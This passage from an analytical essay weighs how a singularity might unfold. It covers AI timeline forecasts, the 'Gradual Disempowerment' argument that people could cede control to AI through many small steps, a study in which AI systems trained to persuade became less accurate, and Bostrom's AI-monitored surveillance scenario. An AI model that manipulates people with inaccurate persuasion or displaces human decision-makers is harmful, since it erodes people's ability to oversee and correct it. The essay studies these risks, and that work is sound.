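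Brain emulation looks further away. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes.

Most forecasts for AI are earlier. Clark's is 2028 and Goertzel's is 2029. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same question had produced a date of 2060 a year earlier, so these estimates can shift by 13 years in a single year. These forecasts also concern slightly different achievements, none of which is a singularity.

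If AI advances as quickly as Clark and Goertzel expect, the people who take the remaining steps will have today's bodies and brains, and many of them already work in the industry. If those steps take until about 2050, the first sizable group of children selected for intelligence might be starting their careers, though selection would have made them only slightly more intelligent. Changes to human biology would have time to matter if AI stalled for several decades, which is possible, and Chalmers's argument allows for centuries.

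Values can change faster than bodies, but usually not within two or three years. If the shortest forecasts are right, premise 4 is a reasonable assumption about what most people want. But one frightening accident could change millions of people's beliefs about AI in a week without changing what they care about.

### People who no longer decide

Humans can lose control over decisions without any change in their biology or in what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that this could happen through many small steps that each seemed sensible, without any machine rebelling.

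Their argument starts with why companies, governments and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people can vote, protest and choose what to buy. Another is that these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If a government treats everyone badly, people may stop working or soldiers may refuse to shoot.

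As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less. A company that replaces its staff no longer has to worry about strikes. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether voters are prosperous, much as some governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens. When people lose influence in one area, it also becomes harder for them to resist losing it in others. Companies with few employees and enormous profits can spend some of that money influencing laws, which may let them automate more.

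People could lose influence even if they still owned AI systems that did what they wanted. Shareholders could tell such systems to slow down, and voters could ask them for honest advice, but ownership depends on laws that governments can change, and many people own almost nothing. Owners would also be competing with one another. Someone who insisted on understanding every decision would lose money to someone who let the AI decide, and might eventually have little left to make decisions about. Kulveit and his co-authors show how people could lose influence in this way, but not how likely it is. Owners might keep their influence, since wealthy people have often kept power for generations without doing any work that others needed.

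Anthropic's AI systems already do about a quarter of its research with little supervision, and they often make better research decisions than its staff. If the same were true of decisions in general, managers who often overruled AI would usually make things worse, and would probably learn to stop. Executives in most other industries have seen little effect from AI so far, so people are handing over decisions fastest in the AI industry, whose decisions matter most to whether there is a singularity.

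A person can also keep the right to decide but let a machine shape the decision. In an experiment published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with AI systems about political issues. Training a system to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but systems that became more persuasive this way tended to become less accurate. The participants were paid, and people who aren't paid to stay in the conversation may be harder to influence.

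Persuasion makes premise 4 less certain, because motives might change when somebody pays to change them. A campaign for restraint could use the same AI systems, but AI companies have better access to them and more money to gain. An official who asked an AI system whether to regulate its developer would have to trust that the developer hadn't influenced the answer. The developer could influence it without intending to, if it trained the system on what users liked and users preferred reassuring answers.

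Attempts to prevent a singularity could transfer decisions to machines too. Since motives are so hard to change, Bostrom considers how states might stop even the most determined individuals. In one thought experiment, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human officers. He calculates that at a cost of $140 a year per person, this could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He discusses the possibility without recommending it. Such surveillance would work without making anybody less selfish, but the people controlling it would have enormous power, and in practice they would depend on machines to identify suspects.

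If people stopped making the important decisions, premise 4 could be true and no longer matter. Even if people wanted exactly what they want today, a singularity would depend on what the machines did and on which companies and states outgrew the others. Machines designed to be cautious might refuse to build more capable successors, as Chalmers and Goertzel thought possible. But if the fastest-growing systems won, restraint would be harder than it is now, because a change in human motives would no longer be enough. Suppose that in 2040 almost everyone came to care more about safety than about wealth. They could stop the work if people still ran the companies and governments, but if they had handed over those jobs in 2030, they would first have to take them back.
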